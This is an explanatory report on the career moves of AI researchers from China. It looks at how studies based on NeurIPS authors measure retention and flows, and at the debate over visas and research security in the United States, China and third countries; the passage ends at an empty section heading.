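# Where AI researchers from China move and what shapes their choices

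## Who counts as a researcher from China, and how moves are tracked

Building an advanced AI model takes data, computing capacity and people who can use both. Many of those people began their studies at a university in China. Some stayed in China, while others went to the United States, Canada, Singapore or Europe for a doctorate and then either settled abroad or went home. Governments try to influence these choices by offering visas, grants and well-equipped laboratories to the researchers they want. They also write research security rules, which are checks and bans meant to stop sensitive knowledge from reaching foreign states through students, staff or joint projects.

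The evidence on whether such policies work is partly numerical, and most of the numbers come from a handful of studies. Their meaning depends on whom the studies count as Chinese and what they count as a move.

### The usual career path

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) tracked researchers through the three usual stages of a career in AI research: a first degree, graduate school and work. MacroPolo was a think tank of the Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, and closed in 2025.

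Students in China first choose a country near the end of their first degree, when they apply for doctoral places. To go abroad, they need an offer, funding and a student visa. They choose again some years later, after finishing the doctorate. By then they have colleagues and referees where they trained, and they need a job offer and a visa that allows work. Later moves have no fixed date. Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, which follows people by the year of their doctorate, puts the lag before decisions to return at roughly seven to ten years.

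The doctorate is probably the most important stage for a country hoping to recruit researchers. Most of the foreign researchers MacroPolo found at American institutions had first come to the United States for graduate school, and a country that attracts few doctoral students has fewer people to keep later.

A host country is any country other than China where a researcher from China studies or works. A third country is a host country other than the United States. A returnee is a researcher from China who studied or worked abroad and went back. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the example of Yang Zhilin. He completed a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and went back to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

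Some careers are harder to track. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), describes the career of Kaiming He, who co-wrote the paper on deep residual learning, whose central idea is now used in nearly all generative AI models. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong, joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and now holds both a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a position at Google DeepMind. Anyone counting researchers has to decide how to classify nearly every step of that career.

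### The first degree as a stand-in for nationality

Scientific papers list their authors' names and employers but not their nationalities. Almost every CV lists degrees, so studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for nationality, on the assumption that most people first go to university in their home country. The largest recent count, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026), defines a researcher of Chinese origin as someone whose first degree is from a university in China.

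Using surnames instead works less well. For *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), the think tank MacroPolo identified 1,087 conference authors with Chinese surnames and looked up where a random sample of 69 had studied. From this sample, it estimated that 955 of the 1,087 were Chinese-born and about one in eight were not.

Sheehan and Zhuang call the first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". It includes foreigners who took their first degree in China and leaves out Chinese citizens who went abroad straight after school. Someone from Shanghai with a bachelor's degree from Toronto and a doctorate from Stanford is counted as Canadian. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, is counted as American. In its 2019 study, MacroPolo tried to identify such people by the location of their high school where it could find one, and warned that those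 it missed might slightly lower the Chinese share.

Counting by first degree also includes people who have since changed nationality. Someone who left Beijing for good in 1998 and became an American citizen in 2010 is still a researcher from China in these counts. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) calls people who work outside the country of their first degree "foreign nationals", although it looked only at their degrees. Foreigners who take a first degree in China also count as Chinese, though presumably few of them are in elite AI research.

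The first degree is the right thing to measure when the question is which universities produce AI researchers, but visa rules go by citizenship. A count by first degree includes naturalised researchers whom a visa ban would not affect, and it misses Chinese citizens with Canadian or British first degrees whom the ban would keep out. The first error raises the total and the second lowers it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

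MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* includes Hong Kong in China and lists Taiwan separately. Under that rule, Kaiming He's Hong Kong doctorate counts as one earned in China.

### How one conference became the standard sample

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most selective. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track that year received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 (24.52 percent).

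MacroPolo (2019) studied the 113 people who wrote the 30 papers selected for oral presentation at the 2018 conference. The first Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute credits to Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee, followed a year later. It drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted at the 2019 conference and traced all 675 authors. MacroPolo repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference with 186 papers and 867 authors.

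MacroPolo staff traced each author by hand, searching LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. They recorded the author's first degree, graduate school, current employer and its country, the country of the employer's headquarters, whether the author was still a graduate student, and whether the employer was a company or a university. A few coding rules affect the results. Graduate students count as being in the country where they study, so a figure for people "working" in the United States normally includes doctoral students. Only the highest degree counts for graduate school, so a master's degree from Tsinghua is no longer counted once its holder starts a doctorate at Stanford. If a paper lists two employers for one author, MacroPolo uses the one that matches the email address on the paper.

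MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points at a confidence level of 95 percent, which means that about 95 in 100 repeated samples would land within seven points of the true share. This margin is consistent with a calculation based on the number of papers rather than the number of authors. For a share near one half, 1.96 × √(0.25 / 175) gives 7.4 points, or slightly less after correcting for the sample of 175 being a sizeable part of the 1,428 papers. Counting papers is more prudent because co-authors often work in the same laboratory and are not independent draws. The margin grows quickly for subgroups. In MacroPolo's 2019 study, one estimate about people who had finished American graduate school and moved on to another employer was based on 14 authors and had a margin of 22 points.

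After MacroPolo closed, the Carnegie Endowment's centre for China took over the series and changed the sample size. Carnegie counted 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, which is more than the main track's total and so probably includes smaller tracks. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of these authors, or about 40 percent (10,280, according to 凤凰网). The career histories came from OpenReview, the website where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own education and jobs (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools processed them and people checked the results.

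A random sample of that size would have a margin of error under one percentage point, but a large sample does not correct for any differences between people who complete their profiles and those who don't. For example, a doctoral student applying for jobs has a reason to keep their profile current, while a senior engineer at a company may not. People can also take months to update their profiles after a move.

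The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* applied MacroPolo's older method to the same 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers and almost 4,000 authors. It estimated that 51 percent of authors started out in China, compared with Carnegie's 57 percent. Chance alone would not usually produce a six-point gap with samples this large, so some of it probably comes from how each team found people and handled missing entries. Small differences between studies, or between one year's study and the next, therefore deserve little weight.

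### What the sample misses

The most serious gap is people who do not publish. Training a large model takes engineers who keep thousands of chips running, prepare data and write the supporting software, and many of them never write a conference paper. The gap is widest at frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them, because several do not publish their methods. A researcher who leaves a university for such a company can drop out of the NeurIPS sample without leaving the country or the field. Carnegie Endowment argues that the conference captures the people most likely to advance the technology, but that was more plausible when the leading companies published more of their work.

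Other sources fill part of the gap, including the lists of contributors that companies attach to new models. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) traced the past affiliations of researchers named on papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese frontier developer. This gets much closer to the people who build frontier models, but one company's staff cannot represent a whole country's. For the wider workforce, *China's AI Workforce*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, analysed 6.8 million job postings in China because so little other data existed. Job postings show which skills employers want and where, but not who took the job or where that person came from.

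NeurIPS is also a single conference that leans strongly toward neural networks and deep learning. MacroPolo preferred it to citation counts, which groups of authors can inflate by citing one another, and noted that studies using citations tend to give China a substantially larger share of world AI research. The conference accepts close to 20 percent of submitted papers, and MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers, although nobody has ranked the researchers themselves. The conference has also grown about fourfold since 2019, so its authors are a much larger and probably younger group than they were then.

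A dispute over American sanctions may distort the 2026 sample. On March 23, NeurIPS published a handbook that tied submissions to compliance with the sanctions. Two days later, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers, according to *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (Caixin Global, 2026). On March 27, the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding attendance and would no longer accept papers from the 2026 conference as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. NeurIPS apologised, explaining that it had mistakenly linked to a much broader set of restrictions than the law required, and corrected the text. If some authors in China stayed away anyway, their share of the 2026 papers will fall even if nobody moved.

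### Location and headquarters

A researcher from China who works for Google in Zurich counts toward Switzerland by location but toward the United States by the employer's headquarters. This case is realistic, since MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* mentions Google's Zurich laboratory among American companies' research sites in Europe. Location is the better measure for a Swiss official who wants to know whether the country attracts researchers. Headquarters is a better guide to which company owns the results and whose compute the researcher uses.

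The studies assign researchers to countries sometimes by where their employer has its headquarters and sometimes by where they work. In 2019 MacroPolo used headquarters, so it counted a Chinese researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing as having an American affiliation. The 2020 article used headquarters for one chart and location for another. Counting by headquarters misses the return to China of an employee who transfers from Microsoft's offices near Seattle to its Beijing laboratory.

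### Stocks and flows

A stock is the number of people in a place on a given date, and a flow is the number who move during a period. Most of the well-known figures describe stocks, including the retention rate, which is the share of researchers with a first degree from a country who work there at the time of the count. People often read a change in the retention rate as a flow of returnees, which can be very misleading.

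The retention rate, meaning the share of researchers from China who work in China, can rise even if nobody returns. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers from China, with 400 working in China and 600 in the United States, so the retention rate is 40 percent. Over the next five years nobody returns, and another 1,000 graduates enter the field, of whom 800 stay in China and 200 go to the United States. Now 1,200 out of 2,000 work in China, so the retention rate has risen to 60 percent, while the number in the United States has grown from 600 to 800.

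A wave of returns would show up in the stay rate, the share of foreigners trained or employed in a country who are still there some years later. In the example, the stay rate for the original 600 is 100 percent. Measuring it requires following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang did this for the 100 researchers from China at American institutions in the 2019 sample by looking up where each of them worked in 2025. Such a study cannot show whether newcomers are still arriving. And if researchers take seven to ten years to decide to return, a stay rate measured three years after the doctorate will be higher than the long-term rate.

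The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain or loss of researchers "in 2025" for the United States and China. These figures closely match the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. They therefore reflect moves made over whole careers, some of them decades ago, and do not measure net movement in 2025 alone.

Deflection, which is movement to one country caused by a barrier in another, is the hardest to measure. A researcher who moves to Singapore after being refused an American visa looks the same in the data as one who had always wanted to go there. To tell them apart, a study must estimate where people would have gone without the barrier, for example by comparing applicants affected by a new rule with similar applicants who were not.

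## The main views on what moves researchers and what policy can do

People who study these careers disagree about why researchers from China end up where they do, and so about what governments can change. Their explanations fall into four groups, and most people hold more than one. Matt Sheehan, for example, attributes past moves to where the best research was happening, but he also wants the United States to make visas easier to get.

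### Work comes first

On this view, researchers go where they can do the best research, and visas make only a small difference. This is plausible in AI because training large models takes experienced colleagues and a great deal of compute (the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI models), and few places have both. A researcher with an offer from a laboratory that does will put up with a lot of paperwork before turning it down.

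In Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan says that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that by 2025 China also offered many such opportunities. This would explain, without any change in visa rules, why researchers moved to America earlier and why China appealed to them later.

Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET examined the careers of 2,000 people with recent AI doctorates from American universities. They concluded that graduates stay in the United States mainly for professional reasons, while immigration difficulties and cultural factors are the main things that push them to leave. Immigration obstacles had grown for two decades by the late 2010s, yet the researchers found no sign that the stay rate had fallen, which suggests that these obstacles were not the deciding factor.

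*Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (Lang, Zhukov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 40 senior recruiters in May 2025. Foreign candidates were raising concerns about American policy, but most recruiters had seen no decline in the appeal of American jobs. Pay helps explain this, since salaries for technical roles at leading American AI companies were about double those at foreign competitors outside China.

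All this evidence comes from people who had already reached the United States or were talking to its recruiters, so it misses students who never applied because a visa seemed unlikely. Lang and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the general AI workforce. They think immigration policy, pay and research funding strongly affect the much smaller group of top academic researchers. Immigration rules can also shape the careers of people who stay. CSET found that foreign graduates who went into business were less than half as likely as Americans to join small companies, partly because start-ups struggle to sponsor visas.

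### Rules decide

Other analysts give visas and official suspicion much more weight. Huang and Arnold (2020), in *Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent*, compared the immigration rules of the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Australia for students, workers and entrepreneurs. All but the United States had passed major reforms to attract technical talent within the previous five years. Huang and Arnold warned that the other four might begin to draw AI researchers away from American universities and employers.

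The argument is most convincing for people choosing where to do a doctorate. They have no job or colleagues abroad yet, and may hold several offers of similar quality. A slightly better laboratory is not worth the risk that a delayed visa renewal could stop them from finishing the degree. Sheehan and Zhuang describe this fear among Chinese students after 2018.

Suspicion can drive away people whose visas are in order. Sheehan and Zhuang spoke to Chinese engineers and researchers who said American customs officials had confiscated and searched their devices or those of friends and colleagues. Denis Simon argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026) that federal prosecutions of scientists with links to China had a similar effect on people who were never charged. He wrote the brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours restraint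 in foreign policy.

This view appeals to governments because they can change visa rules far faster than they can build a leading laboratory. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of 524 AI researchers, suggests that the United States and Britain face largely legal barriers to attracting talent, while China may face more professional, cultural and political ones.

Huang and Arnold acknowledge that immigration policy is not the only influence on where people move, but they left prestige, living costs and career opportunities out of their comparison. It therefore shows which countries had easier rules in 2020, but not how many people moved because of those rules. One of their examples suggests that easy rules are not enough. Australia let foreign graduates stay and look for work, but many could not find a job in their field because employers preferred permanent residents and citizens.

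### Home now wins

A third explanation is that China now trains and employs so many of its own researchers that foreign visa policy affects a shrinking share of the field. Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution call this the problem of "independence", because China produces researchers at the frontier of AI who have never studied or worked in the United States.

In The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, two Stanford students attribute the improvement in China's training partly to rigorous mathematical education from childhood and partly to close cooperation between universities and companies, which share research and infrastructure. By contrast, they say, most Stanford doctoral students each write much the same software tools to run their experiments. The change also affects Britain and the rest of Europe. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports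 that a growing share of leading researchers train in China and stay there instead of leaving for European employers.

China's growing industry also appeals to people who have already left. Zijing Wu argues in The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Wu's example is Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. Apple wanted to hire him when he finished his doctorate in 2019, and he could have taken a research post at Stanford or MIT. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled that Yang expected to regret it for life if he did not try to start a company. Wu dates Yang's return to China to 2019, four years earlier than Sheehan and Zhuang do.

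Wanting to found a company does not by itself explain which country a researcher chooses. Visa rules could have played a part in a decision like Yang's, since CSET found that the United States had no suitable visa for foreign graduates who wanted to start AI companies. Stan reports that Ma and Yang's study for Carnegie also links the broader rise in researchers staying in China to both job openings there and tighter American visa rules. Simon goes further and argues that restrictions encourage China to build its own alternatives sooner. If he is right, foreign rules are one reason more researchers are staying in China.

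China has had much less success attracting foreigners. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, yet for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). This suggests that work alone doesn't decide where researchers go, since good Chinese laboratories would otherwise attract more people from elsewhere. Family, language and familiarity probably account for a good part of China's appeal to its own researchers.

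The number of graduates who go abroad can grow even if their share falls, as in the earlier example of the retention rate. For a small country trying to recruit 50 people, the number matters much more than the share.

### Openings for third countries

Some analysts expect other countries to gain from the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, partly because a small loss of researchers for the United States could be a large gain for a smaller country. For example, imagined figures might put 600 researchers from China in the United States and 20 in a smaller country. If 5 percent of the 600 moved to the smaller country, its total would rise from 20 to 50. Lang and colleagues make this argument for what they call the "middle powers" of generative AI, including the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and some Gulf states. They add that these countries could afford to compete for academics,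 because university budgets for AI research run to tens of millions of dollars rather than billions.

Asia Times names Singapore, Germany and the United Arab Emirates as places already benefiting from researchers disillusioned with both Washington and Beijing. According to Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry* (2026), Chinese start-ups also set up in Singapore to reassure foreign clients that the Chinese government cannot reach their intellectual property, and American companies go there because they can hire foreigners more easily. But a company can move its headquarters to Singapore and leave most of its researchers in Beijing, so new offices are weak evidence that researchers have moved.

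Barriers may also reduce movement overall instead of redirecting it. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects "segmentation", in which elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the contacts and money to cross borders while students, mid-career engineers and early-stage entrepreneurs become less mobile. That would hurt third countries, because the people who could still move would also have the best offers from America and China, and the students whom a smaller country could realistically hope to train and keep would not move.

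Other countries may also find it hard to stay neutral. Asia Times reports that Europe and others increasingly have to choose a side as American and Chinese scientists stop working together. A country that tightens its research security rules to remain a trusted American partner may turn away the researchers it hoped to gain.

### What host countries should want

People also disagree, mostly in the United States, about whether a host country should want researchers from China at all, given that some will go home.

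Sheehan and Zhuang say the United States should try to attract researchers from China. They see the country's pool of research talent, much of which came from China, as one of its strongest long-term advantages. They recommend an "all of the above" strategy: better AI teaching in American high schools, research grants and predictable visas for foreign graduate students, and making the United States a place where researchers from China and elsewhere want to build careers. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know how many people engage in economic espionage, but that researchers from China do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and it is very hard to imagine thefts that match that contribution.

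Simon answers the charge that America trained its competitor by arguing that doctoral students do much of the work in American laboratories. The country therefore gains papers, patents and software even from those who later leave, while those who stay go on contributing. Simon also argues that open collaboration lets Americans see what Chinese scientists are working on. His policy, which he calls "smart openness", would keep education and fundamental research open by default, place strict controls on a defined list of sensitive subjects, and give universities federal money to help apply the controls. Officials would assess the risk of each project, and nationality would never be the only test.

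Johnston and Zegart are less confident. Besides independence, they identify a "retention" problem, in which American institutions train researchers who then leave. Most of the DeepSeek researchers who had trained in the United States went back to China, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they returned. This casts doubt on the hope that people settle simply because they have stayed long enough. However, Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Someone who trained at Stanford and then spent a career at Google would not appear in their data, so the data cannot show how often American-trained researchers leave. Their advice is closer to Sheehan and Zhuang's than their warning suggests, since they want American institutions to earn their advantage instead of assuming it will last.

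Supporters of tighter research security start instead from the idea that training itself transfers knowledge. *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025), by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), sets out this position. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military. The committee asked six American universities about their Chinese students and their links with Chinese institutions. One university replied that all its defence-funded research was "fundamental", meaning that the researchers intended to publish it.

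The House Select Committee on the CCP considers that answer inadequate because the published paper is only part of what a laboratory produces. People who work there also see raw data, repeated experiments, prototypes and discoveries not yet patented, and they learn early where the field is heading. A student can learn all of this without stealing anything. The committee cites the Soviet Union, which trained tens of thousands of Chinese students, scientists and technicians under a 1950 agreement. Many of them later became central to China's nuclear weapons and satellite programmes.

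The Soviet example strongly supports the idea that people take their skills with them when they move, but China had few scientists of its own in 1950. Today, a Tsinghua graduate who applies for an American doctorate could get good training in Beijing instead.

The committee wants the government to refuse visas to applicants affiliated with China's defence research system, in which it includes 58 universities that a Chinese defence agency helps to run, among them Peking University and Tsinghua. If "affiliated" covers former students, whom the committee counts elsewhere in its report, the proposal would exclude graduates of two of China's most important universities for AI. The committee also wants closer scrutiny of anyone applying to study AI at graduate level. American politicians disagree on this, even within one party. Around the time of the report, President Trump said the United States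 would admit 600,000 Chinese students, as Fox News reported.

Sheehan's argument about the size of the Chinese contribution does not fully address the committee's concern about weapons, because he compares total amounts of research, and a few weapons projects could matter more than thousands of ordinary papers. But that concern is a better reason to screen sensitive projects, which Simon also supports, than to exclude most of a large university's graduates.

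Some evidence suggests that returnees pass on what they know. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford research brief, summarises a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues on elite Chinese scientists. They found that one additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a rise of roughly 17 percent in the quality of work, measured by citations, among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. The study covers science in general, and institutions that attract returnees may have been improving anyway.

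People who agree that training transfers knowledge can still disagree about what to do. An article in The Stanford Review says that Chinese researchers took "the tacit art of doing research" home with them, and concludes that the United States should make it easier for such people to stay. It objects to student visa rules that require Chinese doctoral students to arrive on the understanding that they will go home afterwards. Alexander Yen takes a middle position in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. He wants Australia and its partners to offer better funding and few barriers, but also to consider "flight risk" when giving people access to leading mentors, compute and unreleased models. He suggests that governments could ask for repayment clauses, cooling-off periods or reports on later jobs when public money pays for the training.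 Such conditions might put off some of the people he hopes to attract.

Much of this dispute depends on what would happen to a student whom the United States refused. If the student would become a much weaker researcher as a result, refusal slows China down. If Chinese universities can now provide nearly the same training, the United States loses a researcher and China gains one. So the more Johnston and Zegart are right about independence, the weaker the case for broad exclusion.

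### The facts in dispute

Five factual questions separate these positions.

1. Where do researchers from China work now, and do those who went abroad stay there? A rising share in China does not by itself mean that host countries are losing the researchers they already have.
2. What reasons do researchers give for their choices? Their answers can show whether visas matter to them as much as pay, colleagues or family, although people do not always act on the concerns they mention.
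3. What do they do when rules change? If rules decide, a new restriction should send many applicants elsewhere. If work comes first, it should make little difference.
4. Do third countries keep the people they attract? A student who takes a doctorate in Singapore and then a job in California or Beijing has given Singapore a few years of research, but has not settled there.
5. Does it matter for frontier AI where these researchers live? If compute and money set the pace, moving researchers between countries may change little. If the skill of training large models is scarce and people learn it mainly by working together, a few dozen moves could affect which countries are able to build them.

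## Where researchers from China work, and whether the United States is losing them

Most researchers from China now work in China. Among those the Carnegie Endowment traced who had papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 69 percent worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. Another 21 percent worked in the United States, down from 32 percent, and the remaining 10 percent worked elsewhere.

The United States now gets a smaller proportion of China's AI researchers than it used to. The best evidence on whether it is also losing those who had already settled there is a follow-up of 100 people, few of whom have left.

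### The 2025 count

Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap, gives the study's exact counts. The sample has 10,280 authors whose degrees and jobs are known. Of these, 5,903 (57.4 percent) earned their first degree in China, 13.3 percent in the United States, 6.4 percent in Europe, 5.7 percent in South Korea and 4 percent in India.

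The gap between China and the United States is much narrower when authors are counted by where they work. China had 4,174 of them (40.6 percent) and the United States had 3,514 (34.2 percent). Continental Europe had 706, South Korea 487, Britain 312 and Singapore 271.

China's retention rate is 68.7 percent, above Europe's 60.1 percent but below South Korea's 77.2 percent and the United States' 88.7 percent. Nearly a third of researchers from China work abroad. China produces so many researchers that this third, 1,847 people, outnumbers all the authors in the sample with an American first degree.

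China's retention rate does not count a move from Wuhan to Hong Kong as leaving China, because the Carnegie Endowment kept MacroPolo's method. The rate also includes returnees, so someone who spent ten years at Google and now teaches in Hangzhou counts the same as a colleague who has never lived abroad.

Other counts also put China ahead, by margins that depend on whom they include. *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026) summarises a Washington Post article by Damien Ma and collects several of these counts. The share of NeurIPS authors who began their studies in China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 51 percent in 2025, the latter figure from The Economist. Nine of the ten universities where the most 2025 authors had been undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4 percent of authors, and MIT, the highest American university, for 1 percent.

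Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one. China's lead is much smaller among authors at NeurIPS, the most selective conference, at about 1.2 to one by workplace.

The ranking of institutions changed even more than the national totals. In 2022 Google was first, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025, Peking University and Tsinghua were first and second, South Korea's KAIST was third, and Google, the only company left in the top ten, had fallen to seventh. Companies may be publishing less, which would explain some of this change and would mean that the 34 percent figure for the United States is too low.

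### Changes since 2019

The table combines the Carnegie Endowment's figures with those for the 2019 conference, which Sheehan and Zhuang report from MacroPolo's first tracker. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Where researchers from China worked | 2019 (MacroPolo, about 200 people) | 2022 (Carnegie Endowment, 1,460 people) | 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 5,903 people) |
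|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37% | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| United States | 56% | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| Third countries | about 7% | 11.6% | 10.1% |

In 2019, a majority of researchers from China were at American institutions. In 2025, about one in five worked in the United States. Most of the decline came before 2022, but the 2019 figures are less certain because the group was small. They may also overstate the American share because they are based on researchers' institutions.

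The pandemic happened in the same period. The United States barred most travellers from China in February 2020, and China restricted entry the following month. At the end of 2025, the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30 percent of what it had been before the pandemic, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. A student choosing a doctoral programme in 2020 or 2021 had practical reasons to stay in China, whatever they thought of American laboratories.

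Over the same three years, the share of all authors working at Chinese institutions more than doubled in MacroPolo's trackers, from 11 to 28 percent. That is an increase of 17 percentage points, not the 17 percent stated in *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington.

There are two sets of figures for 2022, and they differ in both sample size and results. If 1,460 people from China made up 46.3 percent of the Carnegie Endowment's group, that group had about 3,150 authors, while MacroPolo's published sample for the same conference had 867. MacroPolo found 42 percent of authors at American institutions, while the Carnegie Endowment's figure is 46.4 percent, as The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports. South Korea produced 2 percent of top researchers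 in MacroPolo's count, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, and 4.8 percent in the Carnegie Endowment's.

The share of researchers working in China rose by about 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, whether the baseline is the Carnegie Endowment's or MacroPolo's. The decline in the share working in the United States is less certain, at 12 points from Carnegie's baseline and 8 from MacroPolo's.

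### Why the American share from China can rise while fewer leave

The Carnegie Endowment also found that the share of the American AI workforce who come from China had risen by four percentage points. This is consistent with the fall in the share of researchers from China who go to the United States, because the first figure is a share of the American workforce and the second is a share of researchers from China.

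In 2025, 21.2 percent of the 5,903 researchers from China, or about 1,250 people, worked in the United States. They made up 35.6 percent of the 3,514 authors working there. The same calculation for 2022 gives 31.7 percent, or about 464 of roughly 1,460 authors. The study reports this difference as four points.

Researchers from China working in the United States fell from 14.7 percent of all authors in 2022 to 12.2 percent in 2025. Everyone else working in the United States fell faster, from 31.7 percent to 22.0 percent, so people from China became a larger share of the researchers working there. They now slightly outnumber the 1,214 people who took their first degree in the United States and work there.

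The proportion of researchers from China choosing the United States fell by a third. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports that "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States actually increased", which many readers would take to mean that this proportion grew.

The four-point rise also depends on which 2022 figures are used as the baseline. In MacroPolo's study, people from China made up 38 percent of top researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to Nikkei Asia. By that measure, their share would have fallen slightly by 2025. The difference between the two baselines is within MacroPolo's margin of error, so it is safer to compare 2025 with 2019, when the figure was 27 percent. American dependence on researchers from China has clearly grown since 2019, but may not have grown since 2022.

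All of these are shares of a conference that roughly doubled in size between 2022 and 2025. A rough estimate of the number of people is possible. MacroPolo's 186 sampled papers from 2022 had 867 authors, and MacroPolo gives the number of accepted papers as 2,761, so the conference had at most about 13,000 authors. That is an upper limit because some people wrote more than one paper. In 2025 there were 25,677. Applying the Carnegie Endowment's shares to these totals, and assuming that the authors it traced resemble the rest, gives these results:

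| Estimated NeurIPS authors from China | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 3,400 | 10,100 |
| Working in the United States | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Working in third countries | 700 | 1,500 |

By this estimate, the number in the United States grew by more than half, while the number in China tripled. About one in seven of the additional researchers was in the United States, compared with nearly one in three of the whole group in 2022. Many of the 1,200 additional researchers in the United States were probably there already and had their first paper accepted as the conference expanded, so the increase does not mean that all of them moved there in those three years.

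The supply of researchers is not fixed, and both the United States and China had more researchers from China in 2025 than in 2022. ITIF describes the contest for AI researchers as largely zero-sum, because every Chinese-born researcher whom the United States attracts is one fewer for China. That is true for any one person at any one moment, but both countries can gain researchers as the supply grows.

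The supply of AI researchers from China has grown partly because Chinese universities are so large. According to 凤凰AI研究院, China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with about 500,000 in the United States. People who graduated that year could have been near the end of a doctorate by 2025.

### What the "net gain" and the 30 to 1 ratio count

The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Herald Economy gives the underlying figures, with 2,300 people entering the United States and 155 leaving, and 118 entering China and 1,847 leaving.

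These counts confirm that the balances compare where people earned their first degree with where they work, and do not measure moves during a given year. The 1,847 who "left" China are the 5,903 people with a first degree from China minus the 4,056 of them who work there. Even if 200 researchers had returned to China from the United States during 2025, the study would still have shown a large American gain.

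In 2022, the share of authors working in the United States was 26.6 percentage points higher than the share who had taken their first degree there. By 2025 this surplus had shrunk to 20.9 points. China's deficit also shrank over the same period, from 19.2 to 16.8 points. The United States still gains more researchers from abroad than any other country.

The ratio of 30 to 1 also compares stocks, although the Carnegie Endowment presents it under the heading of talent flows. Its wording for 2022, when the ratio was 46 to 1, is clearer: "46 Chinese-origin in U.S. for every 1 U.S.-origin in China". The ratio compares the number of researchers from China who work in the United States with the number of people who took their first degree in the United States and work in China.

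The ratio does not count researchers from China who moved to the United States and later went home. A Tsinghua graduate who took a doctorate in California and returned to Beijing, for example, is in neither group. But IANS describes the second group as researchers who "made the reverse move from the United States to China", and The Straits Times refers to "the opposite journey". Either phrase could wrongly suggest that only one researcher from China has gone home for every 30 in America.

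The 30-to-1 ratio is also a poor guide to how many Americans China attracts. Dividing 1,250 by 30 gives about 42 people with American first degrees working in China. Some of them are probably Chinese citizens who went to university in the United States straight after school and then returned. The same may be true of many of the 118 "foreigners" in China.

The apparent improvement since 2022 depends on very few people. In that year's smaller sample, 464 researchers from China worked in the United States, so the ratio of 46 to 1 means that ten had gone in the other direction. If 15 had done so, the 2022 ratio would have been 31 to 1, and there would be almost no change since then.

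### How many work in third countries

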